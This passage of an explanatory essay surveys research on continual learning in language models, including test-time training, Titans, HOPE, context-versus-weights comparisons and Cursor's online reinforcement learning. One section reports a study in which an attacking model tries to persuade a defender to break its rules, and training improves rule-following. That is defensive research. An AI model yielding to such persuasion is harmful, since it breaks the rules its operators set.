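Small losses can add up to a large one when a model updates often. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the sparse-memory model lost 11% of its NaturalQuestions score after learning 1,000 facts. At that rate, it would keep about 31% of its score (0.89¹⁰) after 10,000 facts. The losses might well level off, or they might grow as the spare slots filled up, and an experiment with 1,000 facts can't show which. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, 10,000 updates would take nearly six years, though each would contain far more than one fact. At one update a minute, they would take about a week.

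Small losses are also hard to notice. Fan and colleagues graded 3,920 answers from each version of their model, and their estimate of session 8's gain still had a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. A test of that size could not detect a loss of 0.1 points, but a hundred such losses would add up to 10 points. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one might approve every update. Comparing each version with the original as well would reveal the total loss.

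The training data in these experiments was also unusually clean. Lin and colleagues used true statements, rephrased many times. SEAL's puzzles had a known solution, and Fan and colleagues could check every answer against a reference. At work, a model would encounter a mixture of good advice, mistakes, changes of mind and instructions that apply only at certain times. The sparse-memory update doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so it would store a customer's mistake as efficiently as a fact. Preserving old knowledge may even be a problem, because some of what a model learned earlier will be out of date, and the model must overwrite only that.

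Cursor comes closest to answering both concerns because it repeatedly updates its Composer model using real sessions. Composer's success is evidence that this can work in a commercial product. But programming provides unusually plentiful feedback, and engineers chose what to reward and which tests a new version must pass. The result may not carry over to an assistant that learns from one office.

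The experiments provide the least evidence on whether a model can choose what to learn. SEAL's model decided how to phrase its training data, but people picked the puzzles. Fan and colleagues' model chose where to edit and when to give up, but only after the researchers had shown it how its answers were failing and asked it to reduce those failures. Even with that help, a smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion weights, chose badly. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show whether an edit had made it worse at problems it could already solve. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

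## Models built to change their weights while they run

Some researchers are building networks in which certain weights change while the network reads, rather than between periods of use, as with finetuning, self-edits and direct weight editing. People who expect a new paradigm often point to these designs, especially test-time training and two systems from Google, Titans and HOPE. All of them can learn from what a user types without anyone starting a training run. But most of the experiments discard the changed weights at the end of the text, so a good result may show only that the model handles long inputs better.

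### Test-time training

In test-time training, the model treats the text it is reading as training data. It predicts the next piece, compares the prediction with what comes next, and adjusts some of its weights before reading on:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

W is the set of weights that can change, x_t is the piece of input at step t, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the step size. The update is the ordinary training rule, applied while the model is in use.

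Suppose a model has one such weight, W = 0, and multiplies its input by it. The text pairs the input 1 with the answer 2, and the loss is ½(W − 2)², so the gradient, W − 2, starts at −2. With a step size of 0.5, W becomes 1. If the pair appears again, the gradient is −1 and W becomes 1.5. The model would then output 1.5 for the input 1 even without access to the earlier text. Attention would have stored the pair exactly, but its cache grows with every token, while W stays the same size.

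Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built language models with up to 3 billion weights on this principle. Yejin Choi, who argued at Davos for breaking the rule that keeps training and testing apart, is a coauthor. Their model attends only to about the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step that updates one layer in each block in the last quarter of the network. A fixed layer beside each updated one preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

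How much a model gains from updating its weights depends heavily on the starting weights. Tandon and colleagues trained the starting weights to predict well after the model begins updating them, whereas ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well as they are. To do this, they simulated the updates on every training text and adjusted the starting weights according to the result. In a small test, updating an ordinarily trained network barely helped, while a network with specially trained starting weights did almost as well as one with full attention, which can draw on all of the earlier text. A developer probably can't get the full benefit just by switching on updates in an existing model.

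The main experiment compared the 3-billion-weight model with six others: a transformer with full attention, two with restricted attention, and three designs that compress what they read into a state of fixed size. All seven predicted text from books in passages of up to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two of the compressing designs, did worse relative to full attention as the passages got longer. The model with test-time training predicted slightly better than full attention at every length, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. In a 760-million-weight version reading 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.805 instead of 2.827, so the model gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average.

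Some of that lead does not come from learning from the text, because it appears within the first thousand tokens, before the model has updated its weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that weights which will soon change need to suit only the passage at hand, while fixed weights have to suit everything that might follow. The model still keeps up near the end of a long passage, when its attention can no longer reach most of the text, and this is stronger evidence that it learns from what it reads.

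The model with test-time training does not remember details, however. Researchers test exact recall by hiding a detail, such as a passkey, in a long text and asking the model for it. In texts of 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found the passkey 99% of the time, while the model with test-time training found it 6% of the time. A model with the same limited attention window but no weight updates found it 7% of the time. The window covers about 6% of the text, so the model with test-time training seems to have found the passkey only when it was inside the window. These results are consistent with Patel's argument that a learner forced to discard detail has to find the general lesson, but an assistant built this way would still need to keep exact details, such as account numbers, in notes.

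Training is also slow. At 8,000 tokens, the length Tandon and colleagues used for most of their training, training with their code took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention.

### Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model with a frozen core and a small memory network beside it. Only the memory network keeps learning while the model runs, following rules for how much to store and when to forget.

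The memory learns pairs. If a text mentions that Ana is allergic to nuts, fixed layers turn this into a key, which roughly represents Ana, and a value, which represents the allergy. The loss is the squared distance between that value and what the memory returns for the key. If the memory already returns nearly the right value, the gradient is small and little changes. If the text contradicts what the memory holds, the gradient is large. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise", and their full rule is

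S_t = η_t·S_(t−1) − θ_t·∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t)·M_(t−1) + S_t

M is the memory's weights, and S is the accumulated surprise. The step size is now θ, while η now sets how much earlier surprise carries over, which is called momentum, and α sets how much the memory forgets. The network sets all three for each token, using a rule it learned in training.

The one-weight example shows what the additions do. Let M start at 0, with the same loss as before, η = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The input 1 with the answer 2 moves M to 1. If every later input and answer is 0, there is no further gradient, but momentum still carries M to 1.4 and then 1.51. Forgetting then outweighs momentum, and M falls to 0.30 by the twentieth token. Momentum is included because important news is often followed by details that are not surprising in themselves, such as the name of Ana's medicine. Forgetting makes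 room for new information, and removing it from the memory network lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 85.6%.

The best versions of Titans, with 760 million weights and 30 billion training tokens, averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense. A transformer of the same size scored 48.6%, and the best competing model, which combined attention with a compressed state, scored 51.4%. Titans had a much larger lead at finding a number hidden in 16,000 tokens. One version scored 97.4%, while the best of three compressing designs scored 5.4%. That comparison did not include an ordinary transformer, which is usually the hardest design to beat at exact recall.

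*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt Google's Titans design from its description. Google had not released its code at the time, and the description left several details open. The tests used small models and short inputs. Adding the memory raised the score on a film recommendation test from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established recommender scored 0.45. The rebuilt Titans also did not match the original's forecasting results.

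Di Nepi and colleagues also tested something close to learning after deployment by freezing everything except the memory and letting it keep learning from news articles, in up to 50 passes. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly declined with further passes. They suspect that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models were too small to show how a large one would behave, but a Titans memory that lasted for months would have to pass this kind of test.

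### Nested Learning and HOPE

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer as adapting at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the trained weights never change after training. The paper compares this to a form of amnesia in which a person remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new memories. HOPE, the model it introduces to fill the gap between the two speeds, has a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block adds up its gradients over a set number of tokens and then updates its weights once.

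Suppose a model has one block that updates its weights every 10 tokens and another that updates every 1,000, and it reads 900 tokens about the grammar of Kalamang followed by 100 about Manchu. The fast block updates 100 times, and its last ten updates use only the Manchu passage, so they may overwrite what it learned about Kalamang. The slow block updates once, at the end, using all 1,000 tokens. Nine-tenths of those are about Kalamang, so the slow block may retain what the fast block has lost.

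The other half of HOPE is an extended version of Titans. In Titans, fixed layers produce the keys, the values and the settings for learning and forgetting. HOPE replaces those layers with small memory networks that also change as the model reads, so the model can alter how it learns as well as what it has stored.

Behrouz and colleagues trained HOPE from scratch at two sizes, the smaller on 30 billion tokens and the larger on 100 billion. The table gives the average score on the same eight tests used for Titans.

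| Model | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Samba (attention plus a compressed state) | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| Titans, without attention | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| HOPE | 52.3% | 58.0% |

HOPE's lead over the transformer grows from 2.2 points at the smaller size to 4.7 at the larger, and its lead over Titans from 0.6 to 1.2, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. At the smaller size, HOPE falls just short of the 52.5% that the *Titans* paper reported for versions with attention, although the training data were not quite the same. Removing the blocks with different update rates lowered HOPE's score by only 0.8 points, while holding fixed the layer that produces the values lowered it by 3.0. Most of the gain on these tests therefore seems to come from the self-modifying part rather than the multi-speed memory meant to reduce forgetting.

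HOPE was again weak at exact recall. When the researchers hid several labelled items in 16,000 tokens and asked for one of them, the transformer was right 61.4% of the time and HOPE 14.8%. A version that kept ordinary attention and added the multi-speed blocks scored 60.8%, so a developer could combine the two. HOPE did better on a test of reasoning over facts scattered through very long texts. It still worked at 10 million tokens, while large commercial models failed at 128,000 to 256,000. But the researchers had finetuned HOPE for that test and had not finetuned the large models, and they say small models, including HOPE, can do much worse without finetuning.

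In the experiments most relevant to forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues took two existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, made some of their layers update at different rates, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted customer queries and encyclopedia entries into categories that arrived a few at a time. They did better than models using elastic weight consolidation, in-context learning, or a separate learner outside the model. In another test, models read material on Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated from both into English. The ordinary model lost most of what it had gained from the material. A modified model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from studying each language separately.

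Bing Liu, the continual-learning researcher, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". That seems to understate HOPE's result on the translation test, though the test involved learning only two languages in a row. Liu's other objections hold regardless of the scores. People still have to prepare the data and work out which parts of the model should update when, and if several parts are learning at once, it is hard to tell which of them caused a mistake. Transformer adds that none of the benchmarks tested whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real settings.

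When an investor asked how far the work went towards continual learning, Ali Behrouz, one of HOPE's makers, said that it might be enough, "but I doubt that". Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, thought that spreading updates over several timescales could reduce interference with earlier learning, but that Google's results did not solve the problem of forgetting. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought HOPE was far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks, given that Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights. That is roughly 770 times as many as the larger HOPE model has.

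*VisionHOPE* (2026), a follow-up published in September, adapts HOPE's self-modifying part to image-processing networks rather than enlarging the design. Unconstrained updates made the network unstable, and the remedy was to control the step size. Steps that are too large can cause this kind of instability. In the one-weight example, a step size of 2.5 instead of 0.5 takes W from 0 to 5, then −2.5, then 8.75, moving further from the right answer each time. HOPE sets its own step sizes using a network that is itself changing, so a developer who wanted to run it for months would need some assurance that the step sizes would stay within safe limits.

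### When the session ends

*Nested Learning* states that what a model learns at test time "does not persist once the current context is removed". Behrouz and colleagues therefore class test-time training, and memories like the one in Titans, as forms of in-context learning. The weights do change after release, but each new session starts with the ones the developer shipped. An assistant that learned a firm's habits in one session would have to learn them again in the next.

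Resetting the model's weights after each task is sensible when the tasks are unrelated. AlphaProof, the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained itself on easier variants of each problem before solving it, and could then discard what it had learned. Tandon and colleagues note that most test-time training has worked this way, but that people don't reset their minds between tasks. They cite research on a robot that learned from a video stream of its workstation and improved much more when nobody reset it. But that robot sees much the same thing all day, so forgetting is less of a danger than it would be in an office.

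An operator could save the changed weights. In the 760-million-weight model with test-time training, 88 million weights change, which take up 176 megabytes per user at 2 bytes each. HOPE's files would be much larger because, according to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, almost all of its weights can change in a session. Each user's file would be 2.6 gigabytes for the larger HOPE and about 2 terabytes for a similar model with a trillion weights.

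Running the saved models would also be expensive. A server normally handles many users together, reading each weight from memory once and applying it to all their requests. If 50 users have 50 different sets of weights, the server has to read all 50. The operator would also have to keep track of every version and decide what to do with them when a better base model came out.

Storage and serving are problems that money can reduce. Each design would also have to learn in ways that its experiments have not yet shown:

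- **Test-time training.** Tandon and colleagues trained the starting weights to cope with one text of up to 128,000 tokens. Weights saved after a hundred such texts would be a starting point that nobody had trained for. The fixed layers protect what the model learned in pretraining, but nothing stops Wednesday's lessons from overwriting Tuesday's.
- **Titans.** Forgetting would have to be far slower. If α averaged one in 10,000, the memory would keep 37% of a lesson after 10,000 tokens and almost nothing after 100,000, about one day's work for the assistant in the earlier storage example. Keeping 37% for six months would require an α of about one in 12.5 million. A memory of fixed size that forgot so little might fill up, and Di Nepi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the layers around it would have to adapt too.
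- **HOPE.** One version resets each block when its stretch of text ends, so it would need a different rule. In principle, the slowest blocks could go on updating after release and carry lessons from one session to the next. But part of HOPE's protection against forgetting comes from training the blocks' starting values, and that would have to continue after release as well. Someone would also have to decide which experiences should reach the slow blocks, where a mistake would last longest.

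According to the LessWrong post, lasting updates would probably appear first where many users can share the cost, because the provider could compute them offline and serve everyone the same weights. Cursor already does something similar with Composer. The post also suggests that companies could pay for a private checkpoint that keeps learning from their code, documents and internal messages. It argues that a firm that pays $200,000 or more a year for a senior engineer might find this worthwhile, despite the extra cost of storing and serving its own model.

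## When learning in the weights beats longer context and notes

A firm considering paying for a private checkpoint would want to know what it would gain over giving a frozen model good notes. Until 2026 there was little evidence on this, because researchers usually tested weight updates and notes on different tasks, with different scoring rules. Several groups have since tested both on the same tasks. Their results mostly favour context for learning facts about a workplace, and weight updates for changing what a model does once it has the facts. The models they retrained had only 8 or 9 billion weights, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to frontier models.

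### Four kinds of change

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, asked which changes in the world a model can handle with better instructions and which require new weights. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, material in stages. After each stage they tested it on every stage, to see what it had learned, what it had lost and whether it was better prepared for what came next. They compared eight methods:

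| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The model's standing instructions, by rewriting them and keeping the versions that score best |
| ACE | A playbook of written lessons in the model's input |
| SFT | All the weights, by ordinary finetuning on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights, while holding the model close to its version from the previous stage |
| GRPO | All the weights, by reinforcing answers that score above the average for the same question |
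| SDPO | All the weights, by training the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
| Cartridges | A small trained KV cache that goes in front of the input |
| In-place TTT | Some of the weights, with a reset after each input |

In one test, the model studied software tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score in all three subjects. This result favours learning in the weights, but the set-up exaggerates the advantage. Each subject had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so GEPA's instructions, once rewritten for biology, could fail at finance for that reason alone. A developer could also save the finance instructions in a file and bring them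 back for finance questions, which none of the eight methods did.

Harrington and colleagues also tested the model on facts that had changed. They compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, collected 500 altered facts for each of three stages, and asked the model about these and about facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the altered facts, with an F1 score of 0.24 in the last stage, though its optimizer was rewarded on the validation questions, which may have helped. Its score on the unaltered facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had done well when the subject changed, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on the unaltered facts. GRPO learned a little without such a drop.

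Many of the "altered facts" were formatting changes. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the damage to unaltered facts disappeared, but so did most of the learning. Only GRPO and SDPO ended above the untrained model on the altered facts, each scoring about 0.22 compared with its 0.17. This is a small gain from learning in the weights, and the experiment didn't test the obvious alternative of letting the model look up the current article.

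In the third test, the model had to learn a weak and shifting pattern. It read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, training on the years 2015 to 2020 in order. SDFT's accuracy on years it had not yet trained on climbed to about 62%, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. But this is weak evidence, because by the end of the series only one future year was left, with 50 test reports, so 62% means 31 correct answers. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and if all eight methods were guessing, the chance that at least one of them would do so is nearly 40%.

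The last test used chains of web tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and finetuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's from zero to 40.0%. Both approaches helped at every chain length, but comparing them is unfair because the models differed in size and the playbook came from about 30 chains that the agent had attempted itself, whereas finetuning used more than 1,200 successful runs by a larger model.

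Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings, but they warn against reading the results as a final ranking. They have strong evidence that repeatedly rewriting one set of instructions loses old lessons. Their evidence that a large, well-organised store of notes would also be insufficient is much weaker, because they did not test one.

### Context, weights or both

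*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) reports a closer comparison. The researchers tested every method with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks in the same order. The 109 tasks came from four settings: bugs in one software library, errands in one suite of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one financial database. The tasks in each setting shared something a newcomer would have to learn, such as the layout of the code. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before letting it learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

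To adapt through context, the model received full records of its earlier attempts. The best policy kept only the successful ones and stopped adding records when the context was full. Adapting through weights meant training an adapter with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average across all 16 attempts. If 4 attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 earn the same reward, the weights don't change.

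| Success rate | Software bugs | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone added about 21 points and weight updates alone about 8. Adding weight updates to context gained only another 2.2 points, which could be chance. But Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four policies for choosing which records to keep, and GRPO raised the average under all of them, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. GRPO also matched context on the database, where the series was twice as long as the others. Weight updates may need more experience before they help as much as context, but one longer series is only slight evidence for that.

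For frontier models, the best evidence on long series of tasks comes from *Continual Learning Bench*. It measures how much of the available improvement a system achieves:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 without experience and 50 with it, when the maximum is 80, has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, reached 25.4%. The same model with a notepad that it edited itself reached 18.2%. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In another task, which draws on studies of disease, no system learned much, although experts had judged that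 the underlying pattern could be learned.

Context and notes therefore failed to achieve three-quarters of the possible improvement. The benchmark doesn't show whether updating the weights would achieve that improvement, because it included no system that did so. Its longest series is also only 90 problems, much less work than six months in a job. Hou and colleagues expect retrieval to get worse over longer periods as outdated and low-quality records pile up.

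### Holding to the rules under pressure

In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), weight updates performed far better than the alternatives. Qwen3-8B had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing its approach as the defender improved. The defender met each of 100 such scenarios only once, because conversations in real use can't be rerun. To learn more from each conversation, the system stored it and trained on it repeatedly, for up to 50 updates with the best method.

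That method was self-distillation. On scenarios it had not yet reached, the model trained this way followed the rules 61.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% for a model that had earlier conversations in its context. After the whole series, the trained model scored 75.2% across all the scenarios and the model using context scored 24.1%. A model that had learned nothing scored 27.2%, so having the earlier conversations in context did not help.

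The model already had the rules it needed in its input but lacked the habit of following them, which probably explains the result. The same general method, self-distillation, had lowered the average in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment from 28.8% to 27.1% when used alone. One method's failure is therefore weak evidence against storing lessons in the weights. However, Fallah and colleagues tested their own system on a single narrow task, and a more capable model might resist the attacks without any training.

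### How Cursor learns from its users

Cursor has gone further with real users than any of these experiments. It began with Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the loop:

1. **Suggestion.** As the programmer types, the model predicts the next edit and either shows it or shows nothing.
2. **Response.** The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key, or ignores it.
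3. **Reward.** In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. It pays to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.
4. **Update.** Training makes the choices that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative one less likely.
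5. **New checkpoint.** Cursor releases the updated model and starts again. It needs fresh data each time because this calculation assumes that the model being trained made the choices.

In September 2025 one round took between an hour and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. If users had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

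That judgement would be hard to put into a note, and sending the note with every request would be expensive. At Tab's 400 million requests a day, even a 1,000-token note would add 400 billion tokens a day, which learning in the weights avoids.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out in their post on Composer that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Real sessions provide the programmer's actual responses, and Composer gets this feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, well inside its five-hour rounds. In a trial comparing versions on real users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

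These gains are modest, and all the figures come from Cursor, which did not compare its training with giving the model better notes. Its engineers still control each release. Programmers also react quickly, whereas a legal department might wait months to find out whether a contract was well drafted. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would come closer to the office assistant that Patel wants. But Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is noisy and training needs large batches of it, which one organisation may not be able to supply.

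### Facts, habits and new abilities

The evidence favours context over weight updates for facts that a model can look up. Mirtaheri and colleagues counted how often the model consulted the documentation in the app tasks. With earlier attempts in its context, it soon almost stopped, because those attempts already showed how the apps worked. After weight updates alone, it consulted the documentation nearly as often as the untrained model did. Weights can store facts, as the experiments with sparse memory showed, but a note is available at once and is easier to correct. The claim that a firm's notes will eventually become too long or too muddled to use still rests mostly on argument, because no experiment has run for long enough to show it.

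Habits are different, because experience in the context can encourage bad ones. In one app task, the model had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between a user and three roommates. In one attempt, with earlier attempts in its context, it asked each roommate for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and finished without checking. The version that had also trained its weights calculated the right amount in its corresponding attempt and read back all three requests before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for context alone. Similarly, in the database tasks, the model with only context increasingly submitted its corrections without running a query first, and training the weights with GRPO restored much of the checking.

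This fits what happened with Tab and with the rule-following task, and it is the best evidence that changing the weights adds something. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores. A developer might also get the checks more cheaply by writing "verify the result before you finish" in the instructions, but they did not test this. The experiments also do not cover the tacit skill that Patel describes, such as an editor's sense of what a particular audience enjoys. His claim that notes cannot convey such skill rests on his own experience.

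The evidence is weakest for new abilities. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an agent which only retrieves notes can accumulate useful knowledge without becoming more able when the notes are taken away, and that it will need more examples to handle new combinations of what it knows. This is close to Byrnes's position, and his proposed linear algebra experiment would help test it. The clearest new ability in the comparisons came from finetuning, which took a model from completing no three-step chains to completing 40% of them. But that model learned by copying a larger one, and a frontier model has no better model to copy. GRPO doesn't need a teacher, but it can only reinforce successes among the model's own attempts.

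Cursor's larger advances also seem to come mostly from conventional training. Cursor says Composer 2.5 is substantially more intelligent than Composer 2 and better at long tasks, although both start from the same open model. It attributes the improvement to a larger training run, more complex practice environments and new learning methods.

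## How learning from use would change the pace of AI progress

Composer is unusual in making small gains every few hours. A frozen model's ability stays the same while it is in service, so a graph of a product's ability over time is flat between releases and steps up at each one. Learning after deployment would make the flat parts slope upwards. How much this would speed up overall progress depends on how quickly models improve between releases and whether the developer can carry those gains over into the next model.

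### Work that developers cannot rehearse

Learning from use should bring the fastest improvement in work that developers can't turn into replayable training tasks. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay reposted by Vasco Grilo (2026), gives an example. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody would pay for a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. A model that learned from the biologist's corrections wouldn't need these separate pipelines.

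However, extra copies of a model would not shorten the wait for results. Suppose 10,000 copies each help with a lawsuit that lasts 18 months. The developer would see no verdicts for those 18 months, then thousands at once. If it releases a new model every 75 days, the interval between OpenAI's last two system cards, the verdicts will concern choices made by a model seven versions old. The verdicts would still be useful as examples, but Cursor's method needs data from the version it is training. Learning from use could therefore speed up progress in law or politics a great deal and still leave it far behind progress in programming.

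### Merging what the copies learn

In his November 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel described a single model whose copies work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and then combine what they have learned. He argued that because people can't merge their minds this way, such a model would be functionally superintelligent "even without any sort of recursive self-improvement in software", meaning without AI writing the code for better AI. He asked whether Sutskever expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion.

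Sutskever answered in terms of the economy. He thought rapid growth was likely, because once an AI can learn quickly there will be a strong push to deploy it everywhere, unless regulation prevents that. But he said the world is very big and its parts move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster, and called the overall rate hard to predict. He neither accepted nor rejected the claim that merging would produce a superintelligence. Later in the interview he said that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time.

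Merging what separate copies of a model have learned is hard because the right method depends on how much their lessons overlap. Suppose two copies of the two-weight model start at (1, 1). One learns task B, the input (1, 0) with target 3, and ends at (3, 1). The other learns a new task, C, the input (0, 1) with target 3, and ends at (1, 3). Averaging their weights gives (2, 2), which outputs 2 on both tasks, so the merged model keeps only half of each lesson. Adding both changes to the original weights gives (3, 3), which is correct on both tasks. But if both copies had learned B, adding their changes would give (5, 1) and an output of 5 on B, while averaging would give the correct 3. In a model with billions of weights, most lessons probably overlap in part.

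The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested a way round this, which Patel reports in the December essay. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. The developer would train that model on the agents' lessons in batches, a process called distillation, instead of doing arithmetic on their weights. This would cost more, but one training run could take all the lessons into account.

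Neither method removes a tension in Patel's argument. The company-specific lessons he cares about most are the least useful to copies working elsewhere. For example, one customer's invoicing rules may be wrong for another. Pooling would work best for lessons that apply in many workplaces but that no single workplace could teach well, such as how negotiations tend to go wrong.

Combining what a model learns in different jobs would also broaden its skills more readily than deepen them. A model that could do every job as well as a competent employee would be very valuable, and it might notice connections between fields that no specialist would. To become better than the best lawyer at law, it would probably have to learn more from legal work than a lawyer does in a career. Whether it could depends on how much it learned from each hour of that work.

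### An estimate in work-years

All the inputs to this estimate are invented. One million copies that each work 8 hours a day gather 8 million hours of experience. At 2,000 hours per work-year, that comes to 4,000 work-years every day. Suppose that the developer may train on only 1% of this experience, because customers withhold the rest, and that the model learns 1,000 times less from an hour than a person does. The yield is

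4,000 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 work-years a day,

or about 15 work-years a year. A human career lasts about 40. Spread evenly over 500 occupations, 15 work-years would give the model the equivalent of 60 hours in each, or a week and a half on the job.

The result changes enormously with the assumptions. The table shows the yield in work-years for each year of use.

| Share of data the developer may use | Learns 10,000 times less per hour | Learns 1,000 times less per hour | Learns 10 times less per hour |
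|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 146 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 15 | 1,460 |
| 10% | 15 | 146 | 14,600 |

In the top left corner, a million copies together learn about as much in a year as one person does in two months. In the bottom right, they learn as much as 365 people do in their whole careers, which makes Patel's merged superintelligence more plausible. Even these figures treat every hour as new, although much of the work would repeat what other copies had already seen.

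The calculation also shows why Sutskever's concern with efficient learning matters. Learning ten times as much from each hour has the same effect as running ten times as many copies. A developer would struggle to increase its users a hundredfold in a year, but a better learning method could conceivably close a hundredfold gap in learning efficiency at once. Without such a method, a large user base might add little. Patel's figures for reading imply that models learn at least 50,000 times less than a person from the same amount of material. With a gap of 50,000 times, 1% of the data would yield about 0.3 work-years a year. If Amodei's objection to such comparisons is right, that gap exaggerates how slowly a trained model would learn a new job.

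### Would the leader run away?

A developer with even a small lead might be able to build on it, because its better model would attract more users, and their work would give it more experience to learn from. Better models already attract more users. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic's registration statement for a public share sale described how people who try Claude on their own promote it at work, and how its use then spreads from teams to whole organisations. Whether this widens the lead would depend on how much the extra experience improves the model.

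Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model which is 1% better attracts 5% more users, and that their experience makes it another 0.5% better. That gain attracts 2.5% more users, who add 0.25%, and so on. The lead grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2%. In general,

final lead = initial lead ÷ (1 − k),

where k is the fraction of an improvement that comes back after one trip round the loop. With k = 0.5, the lead doubles. With k = 0.9, it grows tenfold, and it grows without limit only if k reaches 1.

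Patel expects k to be small. In the December essay he argues that the first 1,000 copies to work as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suspects the amount learned would follow a power law in the number of copies. If the exponent were 0.3, for instance, a thousand times as many copies would learn only about eight times as much, and a 5% lead in users would yield about 1.5% more learning.

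He may be right about consulting but wrong about fields where rare cases matter. If a warning sign turns up in one job out of a million, a developer whose copies have done 1,000 jobs has a 0.1% chance of having seen it, while one whose copies have done a million has a 63% chance. A large developer would therefore have an advantage in diagnosing rare diseases or detecting unusual frauds.

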